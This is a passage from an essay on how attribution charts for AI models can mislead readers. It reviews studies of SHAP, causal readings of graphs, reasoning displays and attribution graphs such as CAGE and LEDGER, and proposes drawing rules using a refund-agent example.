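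Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These readers had less confidence in the model than those who saw the true charts. But the survey found no difference in how reasonable the two groups thought the explanations were, or in how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants considered it ready. With roughly 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small difference.

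SHAP users made more mistakes reading their charts than GAM users did, and reported more mental effort. The two groups saw different models as well as different charts, so Shapley values may not be the reason. The questions with right answers tested only whether people could read the chart, for example by asking which feature it ranked third. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still not know what the model would do with a different input.

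### Graphs that suggest causes

Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, tested whether a graph's design affects the causal conclusions people draw from it. They showed 136 people the same data as a bar graph, a line graph, a scatter plot and a short text, each on a different topic. In one version, students who ate breakfast more often had higher grades. Participants correctly agreed that such variables went together, but they also tended to agree that changing one would change the other, which the data cannot show. They agreed with the causal statements most when they saw the text or the bar graph, and less when they saw the scatter plot.

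The bar graph reduced 100 data points to two averages. Two further experiments suggest that this grouping explains part of the effect, because people drew weaker causal conclusions when a graph divided the data into more groups. The effect of the marks themselves is unclear, because Xiong and colleagues write in their abstract that dots seem more causal than bars, but in their introduction that dots seem less causal.

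An attribution chart reduces many runs to one number per feature, so it may also lead people to read the scores as causal, although the experiments did not include such charts. That reading is at least partly right for scores from ablations. But the keyword flag for "unacceptable" would get the same kind of bar, even though its score of +0.20 came from the shop's logs and the flag had no effect on the agent.

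Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they interpret a chart. Before the main experiment, 21 people rated the plausibility of causal statements from 0 to 100 without seeing any graph. They gave 91 to the statement that smoking more raises the risk of lung cancer, and 28 to the statement that more use of Internet Explorer would lead to more homicides. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) confirmed with a larger set of topics that people assume causal links before they see any data. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization*, found that such beliefs can change which pattern people notice first in an ambiguous scatter plot. A manager who already thinks that "keep customers happy" makes agents generous may therefore accept a high score for that phrase without asking where the score came from.

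### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

A display can make a text easier to follow without helping readers predict what the model will do. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested displays of chains of thought with 18 people. Each person read three texts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text, one as a timeline and one as nested blocks. For the timeline and nested blocks, another language model had sorted the reasoning into phases, such as a first solution and later checking, and summarized each phase.

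The displays helped people summarize the model's strategy. Their summaries had a median quality of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. The nested blocks reduced the reported workload from 20.5 to 12.5 out of 100, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the displays to plain text. People estimated the share of the reasoning spent on checking far more accurately with the displays, which showed it directly.

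The displays did not help people judge whether the model's answer was correct. Of 18 people, 17 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, so there was little room for improvement. Felder and colleagues note that their system does not show whether the reasoning text matches the process that produced the answer.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, a method that splits a programming prompt or a piece of code into meaningful parts, estimates a Shapley value for each, and shades the parts with higher scores more darkly. The researchers showed six examples to 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the darkest parts were the most important and whether the shading was useful. The median rating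 was 4 for both.

The first rating measures plausibility, because the participants could only guess which parts had mattered to the model, but Vitale and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. The participants did not compare the shaded examples with unshaded ones or predict what the model would do if the prompt changed. One participant worried about accepting code that met the highlighted requirements and overlooking the other requirements.

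A separate test that did not involve readers gives better evidence for the scores. The researchers inserted nonsense sentences and kept only the cases where the model's output did not change. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences 1 to 5 percent of the credit on average, while random scores gave them 16 to 19 percent.

### What each kind of chart implies

Highlighted text keeps each phrase in its context, but shades are hard to compare precisely. A long phrase also covers more of the page than a short one with the same score. FeatureSHAP's percentages add up to 100 for every prompt, so the highlighting looks equally strong whether the prompt changed the output a lot or hardly at all.

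Bar charts make scores easier to compare and leave room for negative scores below zero. They imply little about the order of the steps or the route to the decision. But readers may still mistake a bar's length for the effect of deleting that item. For example, B's bar has a length of 0.5, but the effect of deleting B is 0.7.

A waterfall plot stacks the bars end to end, from the baseline to the final output. This correctly shows that the scores add up, but the totals in between can mislead. For the refund agent, the plot starts at 0.1, rises by 0.3 to 0.4 with A, then rises by 0.5 to 0.9 with B. The 0.4 looks like the refund rate with A alone, which is actually 0.2. If B is drawn first, the total after B is 0.6, but the rate with B alone is 0.4. The SHAP package's force plot puts the same information on a single line, and one participant in Kaur and colleagues' study asked whether reading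 it required calipers.

In a flow diagram, bands run from the features to the decision, and each band's width shows its feature's score. The best-known kind is the Sankey diagram, which engineers first used to show flows of energy. Energy is conserved and takes a particular route, so cutting off a supply of 0.5 units removes 0.5 units from whatever it feeds. Shapley values resemble energy flows only in that the parts add up to a total. A score of 0.5 for phrase B does not mean that 0.5 of anything travels from the phrase to the refund. Arrows may strengthen the false impression of a flow, since Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which arrows conveyed dynamic or causal information.

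If a band passes through a reasoning step on its way to the refund, the diagram also implies that the phrase affected the refund through that step. A list of scores for phrases and steps provides no evidence of this. To test it, the analyst would have to change the phrase, see whether the step changes, and then change the step separately.

### What one link means

Shapley Flow, which scores the links of a causal graph, can justify a flow diagram if the graph is correct. The user supplies the graph and a rule for computing each feature from its causes. The method changes the features from their baseline values to their actual values and passes each change along one path at a time until it reaches the output. It credits the resulting change in the output to every link on the path, then averages the credit over the permitted orders. The total credit on the links into a feature in the middle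 of the graph therefore equals the total on the links out of it.

Suppose the refund rate is 0.1, plus 0.3 if permission B is in the prompt, plus 0.5 if the agent's reasoning contains step M, "This is a small order, so I may refund it". The agent writes M exactly when B is present. Shapley Flow gives 0.3 to the direct link from B to the refund, and 0.5 to each of the two links that lead from B through M to the refund, so B accounts for the whole rise of 0.8. If the user instead draws M as a feature without a cause, the link from B to M disappears and B accounts for only 0.3. The second diagram looks as authoritative as the first, so a reader needs to know who drew the arrows and why.

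CAGE, which Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced, links the sentences of a prompt to the sentences a model writes, and earlier written sentences to later ones. In one version, it replaces an earlier sentence with end-of-text markers and measures how much less likely a later sentence becomes. If $T_{ij}$ is the effect of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$, the width of the link is

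$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},0)}.$$

The formula sets negative effects to zero and rescales the others so that the widths of the links into each sentence add up to 1. Suppose three earlier sentences have effects of 2, 0.5 and −1.5 on the sentence in which the agent grants a refund. Their links have widths of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Effects of 0.02, 0.005 and −3 would produce the same widths, even though the third sentence's effect is now much larger in size than the other two.

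To trace an answer back to the prompt, CAGE multiplies the widths along each path and adds up the paths. Each prompt sentence's score is the probability of ending there if you start at the answer and step backwards at random, using the widths as probabilities. The scores for each sentence explained always add up to 1. This conservation of influence comes from the graph's arithmetic, and nobody has measured it in the model. Walker and Ewetz defend the rule on the grounds that negative values make the totals unstable and can cancel out, and they present the graph as an abstraction of the model's computation.

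The scores can still rank prompt sentences well. Walker and Ewetz deleted sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the probability of the original response fell. CAGE, which includes indirect paths, did better than the same scoring methods without them in all 80 main comparisons, although some differences were tiny. These tests support the ranking, but they do not show that each link in the chart has the right width.

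The interface published with *Thought Anchors* shows the sentences of a chain of thought as nodes, with larger nodes for sentences that mattered more when the researchers resampled them. Solid lines show the order of the sentences, and dashed lines show effects of one sentence on another. Using two kinds of line helps keep readers from mistaking order for influence. When an effect is measured by resampling, it means the later sentence appears more or less often if the model writes something different in place of the earlier one. These effects don't have to add up to a fixed total.

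*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a system for reviewing agents' work, draws a different kind of link. It uses a language model to read the record of a run and label the relations between its parts as "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" or "supports". A "supports" link from the returns policy to a refund would mean that the policy justifies the refund, though the agent might have issued the refund without reading the policy.

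Such links can be very useful to a reviewer who wants to check the work itself. In one example, a coding agent wrote and tested a function that finds shortest paths through a network. It then checked how similar functions handle points missing from the network, added a safeguard and tested again. The graph showed which test covered which part of the code. But Kim and colleagues warn that the labels can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They present two case studies and report no tests with readers.

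In *Graph of Trace*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to check a similar kind of graph, in which a second agent decides which steps of a scientific agent's work depend on which. The experts judged 120 of 125 links correct across seven cases. In some of the errors, the second agent attached a new line of work to the end of an unrelated one, so that independent steps looked like a sequence. The experts rated the system's usability at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for reading the raw records, but the comparison is hard to interpret because one of the lower ratings is 0.8 on a scale that starts at 1. The experts checked whether the graph described the work correctly, but no one changed a step to test its effect.

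### The refund example drawn twice

These two drawings use the same four measured refund rates. Each block stands for 0.1, which a flow diagram could show as the width of a band instead.

```
Shapley values
Baseline          █            0.1
A                 ███          0.3
B                 █████        0.5
Full prompt       █████████    0.9

Separate and joint effects
Baseline          █            0.1
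A by itself       █            0.1
B by itself       ███          0.3
A and B jointly   ████         0.4
Full prompt       █████████    0.9
```

The first drawing fairly summarizes how the credit is divided, but it leads readers to wrong predictions. A reader who subtracts B's band from the total expects a refund rate of 0.4 without B, but the true rate is 0.2. Subtracting A's band gives an expected rate of 0.6 without A, but the true rate is 0.4.

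In the second drawing, deleting a phrase removes its own band and the joint band. Deleting B leaves 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and deleting A leaves 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Both values are correct. The drawing shows everything the analyst measured about A and B.

### Rules for drawing

A caption should state the exact comparison. For the first drawing, it could read: "Probability of a refund for this complaint, compared with a prompt without A, B or C. The scores are averages over all orders of adding the phrases, not the effects of deleting one." Kaur and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial on the scores, but many were still confused about what the numbers on the charts meant. This suggests putting the explanation next to the chart.

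The chart should also show the baseline. A refund rate can reach 0.9 by rising 0.8 from a baseline of 0.1 or by rising 0.05 from a baseline of 0.85. If the chart shows only percentages of credit, the reader can't tell which happened.

A band can't have negative width, so negative scores need their own side of zero or a distinct pattern. Setting them to zero, as CAGE does, hides any phrase that works against the decision. Joint effects need signs too, as the earlier instruction D, "for refunds, follow only the returns policy", shows. D's Shapley value was zero, so a chart of scores would leave it out. A chart of separate and joint effects would reveal the override by showing +0.3 for B, +0.15 for D and −0.3 for the two together.

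The second drawing is more informative, but its largest band, the joint effect of 0.4, is less certain than either score in the first. If the analyst ran each of the four refund prompts 100 times, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.15 for the joint effect and about 0.07 for A's score of 0.3.

A chart of a surrogate's scores needs a separate band for the part of the decision that the surrogate misses. For the refund agent, the equal-weight formula predicts 0.8 for the full prompt and the actual rate is 0.9, so the band shows the remaining 0.1. The caption should also give the surrogate's typical error on prompts that the analyst did not use to fit it, because a surrogate such as KernelSHAP's can match the actual rate for the full prompt exactly and still be wrong about shorter prompts.

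Features that always occur together should share one bar unless someone has tested them separately. In the shop with two templates, the logs support a single bar of 0.4 for A and B, measured from the average refund rate. Two bars of 0.2 would suggest that the shop knows how to divide the credit between them. The repeated education feature in Kaur and colleagues' study had the same problem, and most participants missed it.

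The style of each link should show where it came from:

- **A solid line** means that someone changed the first item, ran the model again and measured the second.
- **A dashed line** means that the two are associated in a surrogate.
- **A thin dotted line** means only that one came earlier.

When a person or a judge model assigns a link by reading the record, as in LEDGER, the link needs a written label such as "judged to support". Kim and colleagues similarly suggest separating order, data flow, checking and evidence, and want graphs to show how each link arose.

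Most of these rules follow from what the numbers mean, and few have direct support from studies of readers:

| Rule | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| Group long reasoning into phases, with details on request | Felder and colleagues found better summaries than with plain text, and less effort with one display |
| Avoid reducing data to very few groups | Xiong and colleagues found weaker causal readings with more groups, but did not test attribution charts |
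| State the comparison in the caption | Indirect: participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues were unsure what the numbers meant |
| Give correlated features one bar | Indirect: only 3 of 11 participants noticed the repeated feature |
| Show the baseline, signs, uncertainty and unexplained part | Not tested in these studies |
| Draw joint effects separately | Not tested in these studies |
| Use different lines for different evidence | Not tested in these studies |

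### Are such charts too complex to use?

A chart that follows all of these rules may be too complicated for the manager it is meant to help. Kaur and colleagues cite experiments in which longer explanations overloaded people and too much detail about a model made people more likely to follow its mistakes. Felder and colleagues dropped a diagram of nodes and arrows after trying it on four experts, because crossing lines made dense reasoning harder to follow. A chart of all joint effects for ten phrases would need 1,023 bands.

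The analyst can show the few largest effects rather than all of them, and combine the rest into one band labelled "all other effects", which keeps the total right. Positive and negative effects may cancel in that band, so its label should also give the largest effect it contains. Further detail can appear on request, as in the reasoning displays that people found easier to use. But the caption, the baseline and the type of evidence should always be visible, because a manager who misreads a chart has no reason to look for more detail.

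Often the manager doesn't need an attribution chart at all. A choice about the refund prompt may require only this table:

| Edit | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the prompt | 0.9 |
| Delete A | 0.4 |
| Delete B | 0.2 |
| Delete both | 0.1 |

It is simpler than either drawing and leaves the reader nothing to work out. But it becomes impractical when there are many possible edits, and it can't summarize thousands of different decisions, so charts will still be useful.

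To find out which format works best, researchers could give one group of managers the Shapley values, another the separate and joint effects, and a third the table for a few edits, then ask them all to predict the refund rate after edits that the table leaves out. They could also record each person's confidence and time. If the format with separate and joint effects made people slower and no more accurate, that would be a good reason to stop using it, even though it contains more information.
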